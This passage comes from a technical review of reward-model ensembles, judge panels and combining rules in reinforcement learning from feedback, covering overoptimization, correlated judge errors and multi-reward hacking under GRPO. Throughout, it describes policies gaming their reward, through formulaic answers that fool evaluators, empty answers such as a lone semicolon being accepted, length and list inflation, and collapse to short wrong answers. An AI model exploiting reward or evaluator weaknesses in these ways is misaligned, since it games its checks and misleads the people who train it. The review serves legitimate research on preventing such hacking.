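| KL penalty | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
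| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The best score is 1.43 with one reward model and 1.75 with an ensemble built from different pretraining seeds, which peaks at half the penalty. Scores in all three columns fall after their peaks. The ensemble's later peak could be partly an artefact, because averaging narrows the spread of the scores, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started, but that would not easily explain why the peak is also higher.

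With the largest reward models, the evaluator's score for the model trained against the pretraining ensemble kept rising even at the weakest penalty Eisenstein and colleagues tried. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. When they instead judged the answers with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen this data, they found more cases where further optimization made the answers worse.

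### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble had prevented. On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong.

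Policies picked up these habits whether they were trained on the ensemble or on one of its members. People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, for instance, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are useful for flagging uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but can be wrongly confident far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then differ little, so an uncertainty penalty has little effect.

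### Why the two studies disagree about the worst-case rule

Coste and colleagues found that the worst-case rule worked in cases where the mean failed, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the mean. In their best-of-n tests on Reddit summaries with different pretraining seeds, the worst-case rule scored slightly higher than the mean with the smallest reward models (−0.086 against −0.130) and lower with the largest (0.735 against 0.831). On the assistant task, it scored lower at every size.

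Differences in the two experiments' conditions probably explain most of this. Taking the minimum protects against large errors by individual models but adds noise, so it is most useful when the search is wide enough to find such errors. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the mean failed most clearly with 44-million-parameter models trained on labels that were wrong a quarter of the time, and a search over up to 12,500 candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues searched over at most 64 candidates and used models with up to 3 billion parameters, so the minimum had less to protect against.

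Two details support this explanation. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the mean performed well when the labels were clean. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the minimum did better with their smaller models because those models' scores varied more. But neither study varied label noise, model size and search width together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A developer with large reward models and a narrow search has little reason to prefer the minimum, but that reason gets stronger as the search widens or the labels get noisier.

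### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single reward model. Averaging parameters is different from averaging scores, because a neural network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. The average of two unrelated networks would normally be useless, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model usually stay close enough that averaging two of them gives a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies.

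On summarization, a policy trained with WARM, which averages several reward models, beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the researchers' automated stand-in for human preference. During reinforcement learning, the score from a separate control model rose and then fell. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

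Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging reward models' weights handles mislabelled data better than averaging their scores. Each fine-tuning run memorizes wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights tends to keep what the runs have in common. But it can't remove a mistake that all the runs learn. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or unsure annotators often judge responses by length, bullet points or politeness. Every run can pick up those habits from the data.

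Weight averaging also requires the reward models to share a pretrained model. This rules out combining differently pretrained reward models, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Ramé and colleagues add some variety by starting the reward models from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, but these all share the same pretraining.

WARP (2024), a follow-up method cited in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), averages policies instead of reward models. This may change the final policy, but it doesn't correct the reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) says that ensembles and weight averaging make reward models more robust but don't fully eliminate exploitable blind spots.

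### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

If shared pretraining is the problem, a panel of models from different companies might solve it. Several studies have examined how similar such models' mistakes are, but none trained anything against the models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues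 (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer.

This matters for judging because a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, although they didn't always choose the same wrong answer.

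*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the effective size of a panel. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

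The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Choosing one judge per family didn't help either, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

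The items came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, so everyday errors may be less common. The judges are also no longer the strongest models available, but if Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy still holds, stronger judges may make fewer mistakes and share a larger fraction of them.

Mistakes shared by every reward model in an ensemble can be a problem under optimization even when they are rare, because a wide search is likely to find them and training can make them more common.

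### Training against a varied panel

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did train a model against a panel of evaluators from several model families. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. An evaluator read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". The evaluator didn't see the true answer.

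Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% when the policy acted as its own evaluator. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated statements of the final answer or claims that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had again learned templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

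This rule was already more conservative than a plain average of probabilities. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the plain average is about 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of about 0.31. One low score could therefore reduce the reward sharply. The collapse suggests that low scores became too rare, or not low enough, to stop the policy.

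The test was harsh in other ways. The loss function had no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had needed for full protection under PPO. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so training changed the panel. All four were small base models, and a panel of stronger judges might hold up longer. Still, the experiment is good evidence that mixing model families doesn't by itself stop a policy from finding shared weaknesses.

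### Does a cautious starting point help?

Another form of caution, keeping the policy close to a trusted reference model before optimizing it against an ensemble, increased reward hacking in an experiment by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of attachment to the reference model, then optimized each version against the average of three reward models. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage was 31 for the weakest attachment, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest.

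All three runs used the mean, so the result isn't evidence against conservative combining rules. It is only weak evidence for the claim it was meant to support, because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The attachment setting also scaled the KL penalty in the later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cautious start.

The damage measure is questionable too. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its starting value, subtract the true reward from the proxy reward, and add up only the positive differences. In the run with the weakest attachment, the difference swung to about −3 million, as would be expected if the first batch contained no correct answers and later accuracy was divided by almost zero. Because the measure ignores negative differences, such a run could look nearly undamaged merely because its accuracy started so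 low.

The measurements also contradict much of Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, which is that stronger attachment makes answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. The three policies' outputs were almost equally random before the later training, and the most attached policy's answers were the closest to that data. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with attachment, but only from 1.80 to 2.09.

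### Delay, a higher peak or immunity

Fixed ensembles often delay overoptimization and raise the best target score that training reaches. Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects, and Ramé and colleagues found them with weight averaging. The gains come mainly from removing errors specific to individual reward models, so the gains are larger when the models differ more.

The strongest evidence that ensembles can prevent overoptimization is Coste and colleagues' finding that the conservative rules showed none in best-of-n sampling, even with flipped labels. But the results could look the same if the rules only delayed it. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, β sets how fast errors erode the gain. Halving it doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the initial policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about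 150 candidates. With β = 0.125 it comes at about 24 million, so a search over 12,500 would show only improvement. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and there the conservative rules did not fully prevent overoptimization without a KL penalty.

A delay is useful only if the developer stops in time, and the ensemble's score may keep rising after the target has started to fall. Knowing when to stop requires some outside evidence, but perhaps not much. When Rentschler and Roberts gave their single evaluator the true answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable through the extended training. With true answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse, so even that few protected it better than three additional evaluators had.

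## Does a learned combining rule beat a plain average?

The mean and the minimum treat every scorer alike. A developer with evidence about which scorers are reliable can instead fit the combining rule to that evidence and freeze it before optimizing. This is a form of *stacking*, the general machine-learning technique of fitting one model to the outputs of others.

The possible gain from learning weights depends on how unequal the judges are. For two judges whose independent errors have variances of 1 and 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the plain average. But if all the judges are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, equal weights are best, and a fitted weighted sum can at best match them.

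### Fitting weights with and without labels

If people have rated answers, a developer can use ordinary regression to find the weights that bring the combined score closest to the ratings. If people have chosen between pairs of answers, the developer can find the weights that make those choices most probable under the logistic formula used for reward models.

Judges' accuracy can also be estimated without labels, from how often they agree. Suppose three judges mark answers right or wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that half the answers are right, and that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Define a judge's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two judges, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges.

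Three judges therefore give three equations with three unknowns. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's squared edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the data equally well, so the developer also has to assume that most judges are better than chance.

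Shared errors can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose all three judges are really 70% accurate, but A and B are copies of one model, so they always agree with each other. Each agrees with C on 58% of answers. The calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for A and B and 58% for C. A rule built on these estimates would ignore C, the only judge that adds independent information.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

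Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a more flexible rule. Their reward model, ArmoRM, gives each answer 19 scores and weights them differently for different prompts. They built it in four steps:

1. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and added a layer with 19 outputs. They fitted this layer to ratings from eight datasets, so that each output predicts one quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. Ratings keep information that pairwise choices lose, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gives the same choice as a pair rated 2 and 3.
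2. They corrected the scores for verbosity, because most of them tended to rise with it. From each score they subtracted λ times the verbosity score, choosing a separate λ for each so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback.
3. They added a *gating network*, a small neural network that reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights. The weights can't be negative and always sum to 1. For a prompt that might draw out an unsafe answer, for example, the network should put more weight on safety.
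4. They trained the gating network on ten datasets of pairwise choices, with everything else frozen.

ArmoRM's final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. The gating network doesn't take the answer as input, so the weights are fixed for each prompt and a policy can't shift them by changing its answer. The policy can still exploit errors in any score that has a large weight.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The reward model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen layers scored 83.6. Most of the improvement over that model came on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). But Wang and colleagues don't compare ArmoRM with a plain average of the same 19 scores, so the improvement could come as much from the extra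 ratings as from the gating network.

### Accuracy on existing answers

Two other studies include a plain average, and both test it on fixed sets of answers that nobody has optimized. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from the errors that judges share. They modeled each judge's score as depending on true quality, hidden confounders such as length or style, and direct links between particular judges.

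For numerical scores, Zhao and colleagues start from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how closely two judges are related once the other judges are accounted for. Direct links between judges affect only a few entries of this matrix, while a hidden factor leaves a simple pattern across many of them. They split the matrix into these two parts, extract the hidden factors from the second, and assume that the strongest shared factor is quality.

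Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can separate quality from errors the judges share using scores alone. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and filter out actual quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

CARE was tested with panels of 11 to 20 judges on 12 public datasets. On each of the six with numerical ratings, its error was between 5% and 33% lower than the plain average's. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, compares CARE with a majority vote on one dataset. Compared with the plain average on that dataset, the reduction is about 9%.

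On the six classification and preference datasets, the same version of CARE did worse than the plain average on three, once by 9 percentage points. A second version, which treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables, beat the plain average on all six, by 1 to 13 points. So a developer can lose accuracy by fitting the wrong statistical model to the judges.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the second version on empty answers known to fool judges. A majority vote accepted a lone semicolon as correct 44% of the time, and CARE never did. For the one-word answer "Solution", CARE reduced the acceptance rate only from 56% to 37%. Training would strongly reward a policy for finding whichever tricks still work.

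*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) had ten judges score 2,000 answers on separate criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity. It fitted rules that used these scores to predict ratings from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 54.4% for linear regression, 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge.

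Linear regression therefore achieved more than half of the network's lead over the plain average. This measure also penalizes a rule for using the wrong scale, so some of the lead might disappear if the task were only to pick the best answer. The ratings came from a language model, so they could share errors with the judges.

Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores, for example by making judges harsher or more reluctant to give extreme scores. The plain average's explained variation fell by up to 40%, while the learned rules stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to the rules learning a correction for each judge during fitting, so the rules can only correct distortions present in the fitting data. The learned rules were more vulnerable to bad labels, which can't affect the plain average because it isn't fitted to labels. When half the labels came from raters with a consistent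 bias or a compressed scale, their explained variation dropped below 40%.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-n selection is a harder test, because picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers that the combined score overrates. The strongest results for a learned rule come from Weaver, a method tested in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). The four sets of test questions cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and judges scored them.

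Weaver converts each score into a right-or-wrong verdict, using labels for about 1% of the questions. It discards scorers that accept or reject nearly everything and estimates the accuracy of the others from their patterns of agreement. It then picks the answer most likely to be correct given all the verdicts. The accuracy estimates and the final choice both assume that scorers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the answer is right.

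Weaver beat a plain average of the same scorers by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset and panel. On average, it picked a correct answer to 87.7% of the questions. The first of the 100 answers to each question was correct 68.4% of the time, and 91.9% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 100. An average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%, but it used different scorers from Weaver.

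Some of that lead comes from discarding bad scorers. In a separate test, Weaver averaged 79.4% when it kept every scorer and 85.2% when it dropped those with extreme acceptance rates. A developer could drop the same scorers before taking a plain average.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fitted weights to labels. When they used the correct answers to all the test questions, which a developer wouldn't have, the weighted rules beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average, more than the weights had gained. Estimating accuracy from agreement avoids most of this loss because it can use every unlabelled answer, but the estimates are less accurate when the independence assumption fails.

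In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used Weaver to check room layouts and poster designs. Their scorers were short programs, written by a language model, that tested whether a layout matched its description. With about ten labelled layouts, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote, the best single program or a regression fitted to the labels. But it failed when it relied only on its own filter for bad scorers, so the researchers had to use the labelled layouts to remove more of them.

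Afrin and Shihab found no such advantage for learned rules when they compared six ways of combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab used 120 of the problems to fit the rules and another 120 to test them. Only 44 of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32.

The plain average chose a correct answer to 12 problems. The minimum, the mean with an uncertainty penalty, and weights fitted to the judges' covariances each got 13. CARE got 11, and the single judge that had looked best beforehand got 9. None of these differences from the plain average was statistically clear.

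Using a panel of five judges instead of a single judge raised the share of problems with a correct choice by 0.028, averaged over all the judges (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). It also reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. The best single judge overstated quality by 0.104 more than the plain average did, while the fitted covariance weights overstated it by about as much as the plain average.

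This is weak evidence that learned rules don't work. The experiment covered one task, and the language model solved only 3% of the problems on an average attempt, which left few correct answers to choose from. The 95% interval for the fitted weights' performance runs from 1.7 points below the plain average to 4.2 points above it, so it includes the lower end of Weaver's gains.

The panels were also very different. The success rates of Weaver's 33 scorers differed by up to 37.5 points, so it had many bad scorers to discount. A panel of five similar judges would give a learned rule much less room to improve on a plain average.

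### The cost of estimating weights

Suppose J judges have normally distributed errors, and a developer wants weights that sum to 1 and minimize the variance of the combined error. If negative weights are allowed, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and **1** is a column of ones. But the developer has to estimate Σ from n answers of known quality.

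We can calculate how much error learning the weights adds by treating the problem as a regression. Because the weights sum to 1, the combined error equals the last judge's error minus a weighted sum of J − 1 differences, each between the last judge's error and another judge's. Choosing the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error is therefore the same as regressing the last judge's error on those differences.

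When a regression has p normally distributed predictors and an intercept, estimating the coefficients multiplies the variance of its errors on new data by 1 + p/(n − p − 2), on average. This leaves out the error in the intercept, which shifts every answer's score equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Setting p = J − 1 gives

variance with estimated weights / variance with the best weights = (n − 2)/(n − J − 1)

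With J judges and n calibration answers, the fitted weights have roughly 1/(1 − J/n) times the lowest possible variance. For ten judges, this ratio is 2.0 with 20 calibration answers and 1.009 with 1,000. The problem would not be visible in the calibration data, where weights fitted to 20 answers would appear to have about half the lowest possible variance instead of twice it.

Learned weights are worth using only if they reduce error by more than estimating them adds. Suppose ten judges have independent errors, five with variance 1 and five with variance 4. The plain average has an error variance of 0.25, and the best weights would reduce it to 0.16. Weights estimated from 20 calibration answers give an error variance of 0.32, so the plain average is better. The two methods are equal at 27 answers, and with 1,000 the estimated weights come very close to 0.16.

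A developer can reduce the error from estimating weights by ruling out negative weights or pulling the estimates towards equality. Afrin and Shihab ruled out negative weights and used a method that steadies the covariance estimates. Even without these precautions, estimating weights for five judges from 120 independent calibration answers would increase the variance by only 3.5%. Estimation error is therefore unlikely to explain why their weights didn't clearly beat the plain average.

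The formula applies to one fixed set of weights. A gating network like ArmoRM's has to learn how the weights vary between prompts, so it needs far more data.

### When optimization changes the answers

More calibration data makes the weights more precise, but only for answers like those in the data. Optimization produces different answers, and the weights that work best for ordinary answers may work poorly for them.

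Suppose only one answer in 1,000 in a dataset is harmful, and a harmful answer should lose 10 points. The harmlessness score reflects this, but with random noise of variance 1. Nearly all the variation in the score is noise, so regression gives it a weight of only 0.09, and a harmful answer loses about 0.9 points. That weight is right for predicting ratings of ordinary answers. But if harmful content raises the helpfulness part of the reward by more than 0.9 points, training will favour harmful answers. If half the answers in the dataset were harmful, the fitted weight would be 0.96 and the penalty 9.6 points.

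Sprejer and colleagues' results may include an example. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to one of their learned rules, and they call this low contribution concerning for safety-critical uses. They don't establish the cause, but a shortage of harmful answers would have this effect.

Learned weights can also increase how much a policy gains by fooling a single judge. If one of five judges overrates an answer by 10 points, the plain average rises by 2. If that judge did best on the calibration data and has a weight of 0.6, the weighted score rises by 6.

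Corrections for a known bias have a similar weakness. ArmoRM's scores are uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, but they may be correlated with it on the answers a policy learns to write. Suppose a helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for each point of verbosity on the reference data, and the correction subtracts 0.5 per point. If the score rises by 0.8 per point among unusually long answers, a policy that writes such answers still gains 0.3 for each extra point of verbosity.

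Weights chosen to cancel a bias that two judges share can increase it instead. For example, twice judge B's score minus judge A's score cancels the bias only while A's bias is twice B's. If optimization leads to answers on which B's bias is twice A's, the combined score has 1.5 times B's bias.

### Tests under reinforcement learning

A direct test would train one policy on a learned combination of scores and another on the plain average of the same scores, then compare them at equal KL divergence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with Weaver to future work. They did train a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance while using a tiny fraction of the compute. This model would be practical to use in training, but the policy would then be optimizing against one small network, with weaknesses that the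 original panel might not have.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, came closer to a direct test with a two-level reward model. The outer level sends each conversation to one of five specialist models based on the type of task. Within each specialist, several experts assess separate qualities, such as empathy in roleplay, and a small network combines their internal representations into one reward. Quan trained the experts on labels from a commercial language model and the combining network on human preferences.

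Quan then optimized a 1.8-billion-parameter model for roleplay, using only the inner level. The baselines were ensembles of five reward models, combined by the mean, worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule. The learned combination gave higher gold scores at the same KL divergence in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n, all the ensembles showed some overoptimization past about 8,000 candidates, while the learned combination stayed stable up to 60,000.

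This is the most encouraging result for learned rules under strong optimization, but the combining rule may not be what caused it. The experts had extra labels for each quality, which the ensembles lacked. The ensemble members differed only in their random seeds, the kind of variety that helped least in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The gold model was also tuned on Quan's task data. Unlike ArmoRM's gating network, Quan's combining network reads the answer as well as the prompt, so it gives a policy one more component to exploit.

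Fu and Xue (2026) also trained policies with PPO in *UMM-RM*, but their learned weights combine parameters instead of scores. They copied parts of a language model into eight experts, trained the experts together on preference data, and merged them into one reward model. One expert always had a weight of 0.75, and the other seven shared the rest in proportions fitted to 1,000 preference pairs.

Those proportions probably stayed almost equal. The fitting started from equal weights and ran for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If Fu and Xue used Adam for this stage, as they did to train the reward model, the seven weights could not have ended up more than about 4% apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence about merging experts than about learning how much to trust each one.

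With a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early in training and then collapsed. With the merged model, it peaked higher and declined less. Results against the mean of four reward models were mixed. When a language model compared the final policies' answers, the policy trained with one version of the merged model won 11.8% of comparisons and lost 17.1%, while the policy trained with another version won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. The rest were ties.

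Fu and Xue also trained policies against the unmerged experts, with a learned router choosing which experts to use for each piece of text. When the router used six of the seven optional experts at a time, the gold score generally rose throughout training. With the merged experts, the score reached a higher peak but then declined.

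## Can combining sound objectives create a failure that none of them has alone?

Most of the scores considered so far have estimated the same thing, the quality of an answer, so if two of them disagreed, at least one was wrong. Correctness and brevity are different objectives, so a short wrong answer should score high on brevity and low on correctness. Neither score contains an error that averaging could cancel. Adding them instead determines how much correctness is worth giving up for a shorter answer. If that tradeoff is set badly, training can exploit it even when both scores are accurate.

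The same attribute can serve either purpose. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity to estimate one target better. They wanted reward models that work well on prompts unlike their training data. Their model has a shared network with two output layers. One learns from pairwise choices using the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, and the other learns from attribute ratings using squared error.

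On unfamiliar prompts, this joint model beat all the baselines in both PPO and best-of-n, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Its pairwise output alone did about as well as the average of both outputs, so the gain seems to come from what the shared network learned and not from combining scores. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the two kinds of model separately and averaged their scores, the combination did worse in best-of-n than the pairwise model alone, which they blame on the weaker attribute model. Better estimates still leave open how much correctness to give up for a shorter answer.

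### Four ways to combine two objectives

Suppose correctness and brevity each score 0 or 1. The table compares a weighted sum, with two choices of weights, against three other rules.

| Answer | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Constraint | Per-objective normalization | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | ν | 0.42 | 0 |
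| Right and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1 + ν | 2.73 | 1 |

The goal here is to maximize correctness under the constraint that average brevity stays above some level. Training adds brevity to the reward with a weight ν, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while answers are too long and falls once enough of them are short.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) propose per-objective normalization in *MO-GRPO*. Like *GDPO*, it normalizes each objective separately before adding the results, but it doesn't then rescale the sum over the batch. The column shows advantages for a group of eight answers: three wrong and long, three wrong and short, one right and long, and one right and short.

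With equal weights, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long right one. Gating is the only rule in the table that never gives a wrong answer credit for being short.

### Why the easier objective wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze a simple model in which a policy answers one question using one of three strategies:

- Giving up produces an answer that is neither right nor short.
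- The brief strategy always produces a short answer, which is right with probability η.
- The careful strategy produces an answer that is both right and short with probability η. Otherwise the answer is right but long with probability ρ, and neither right nor short the rest of the time.

η measures how compatible the objectives are, and ρ measures how reliably careful work succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the careful strategy is right 91% of the time and the brief strategy 10%. But the brief strategy has the higher expected reward under equal weights, 0.55 against 0.505. Its advantage is (1 − η)(1 − ρ)/2, which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1.

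Li and colleagues call a combining rule *symmetric* if swapping the scores doesn't change the result. They prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually leads to the brief strategy from any starting mix. This holds for every symmetric rule that rewards one success more than none and never penalizes an extra success.

The proof compares the two strategies using the same random draws. With probability η, both produce an answer that is right and short, so they score the same. Otherwise, the brief strategy always achieves one success, while the careful strategy achieves one only with probability ρ. A symmetric rule scores both kinds of success equally, so the brief strategy never scores lower than the careful one and sometimes scores higher. GRPO's advantage for an answer rises with that answer's score when the rest of the group stays fixed. The brief strategy therefore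 has the higher average advantage, whatever the current mix of the two strategies.

That doesn't finish the proof, because GRPO adjusts common strategies faster than rare ones, and the careful strategy can therefore become more common for a while. The rest of the proof shows that the strategy of giving up dies out, and that the brief strategy then replaces the careful one. In a calculation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the policy started careful 45% of the time and brief 5%. The careful strategy became more common at first, but after about 10,000 updates the policy was brief 99% of the time. If the target is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, its value rises and then falls towards 0.19, whereas the careful strategy would have given 0.83. This resembles ordinary overoptimization, even though both scores are exact.

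Li and colleagues use the term *multi-reward hacking* for cases where the policy that maximizes the combined reward does worse on the target than some policy with a lower combined reward. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the developer wants. Someone who valued a short wrong answer as much as a long right one should prefer the brief strategy. The equal sum fails because it is the wrong proxy for a developer who cares more about correctness. The theorem also shows that a good starting policy gives no lasting protection.

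The theorem leaves out sampling noise, clipping and the KL penalty. It also assumes one strategy earns the easier reward every time. Convergence can be very slow, taking about a million updates in one case with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, so a real training run might end before the takeover. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, where the outcome can depend on the starting mix if the objectives are compatible enough.

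### How normalization cancels a small weight

Giving brevity a small weight may not prevent the failure, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the weighting. This can happen even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which give the careful strategy in the example a much higher expected reward.

Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short ones score 0.1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. Each short answer gets an advantage of 0.075/0.043, or about 1.73. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation scales with the weight.

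If one of the long answers had been right, it would have received an advantage of 2.62 and each short answer −0.13. The small weight therefore works only when the group contains a right answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two models in the main experiments, solved 6.8% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt. At that average rate, at least 57% of groups of eight would contain no right answer.

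GRPO can even reduce the weighted reward it is supposed to maximize. Li and colleagues analyze a case where no answer can be both right and short, and a careful strategy succeeds 30% of the time. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the careful strategy has an expected reward of 0.27 and the brief one 0.1. GRPO still converged to the brief strategy from a starting mix of 60% brief and 10% careful, and it did so for every brevity weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the correctness weight.

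Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, preserves the weights' effect. In the same model, it selects the careful strategy whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is below ρ. This suggests a simple fix, but Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr. GRPO only under equal weights.

Their own remedy is *trust-anchored gating* (TAG). It chooses one reward as the anchor and gives credit for the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness as the anchor,

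reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for brevity. Setting λ = 1 gives the gating column in the table. In the group of eight wrong answers, every score is now zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group instead of learning to be brief. A second theorem shows that GRPO's average update then leads to the careful strategy from any starting mix, as long as careful work sometimes produces a right answer that is long.

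### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. A response counted as correct if it matched the known answer. The extra reward went either to responses under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or to responses with a negative final answer. The table shows *pass@4*, roughly the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

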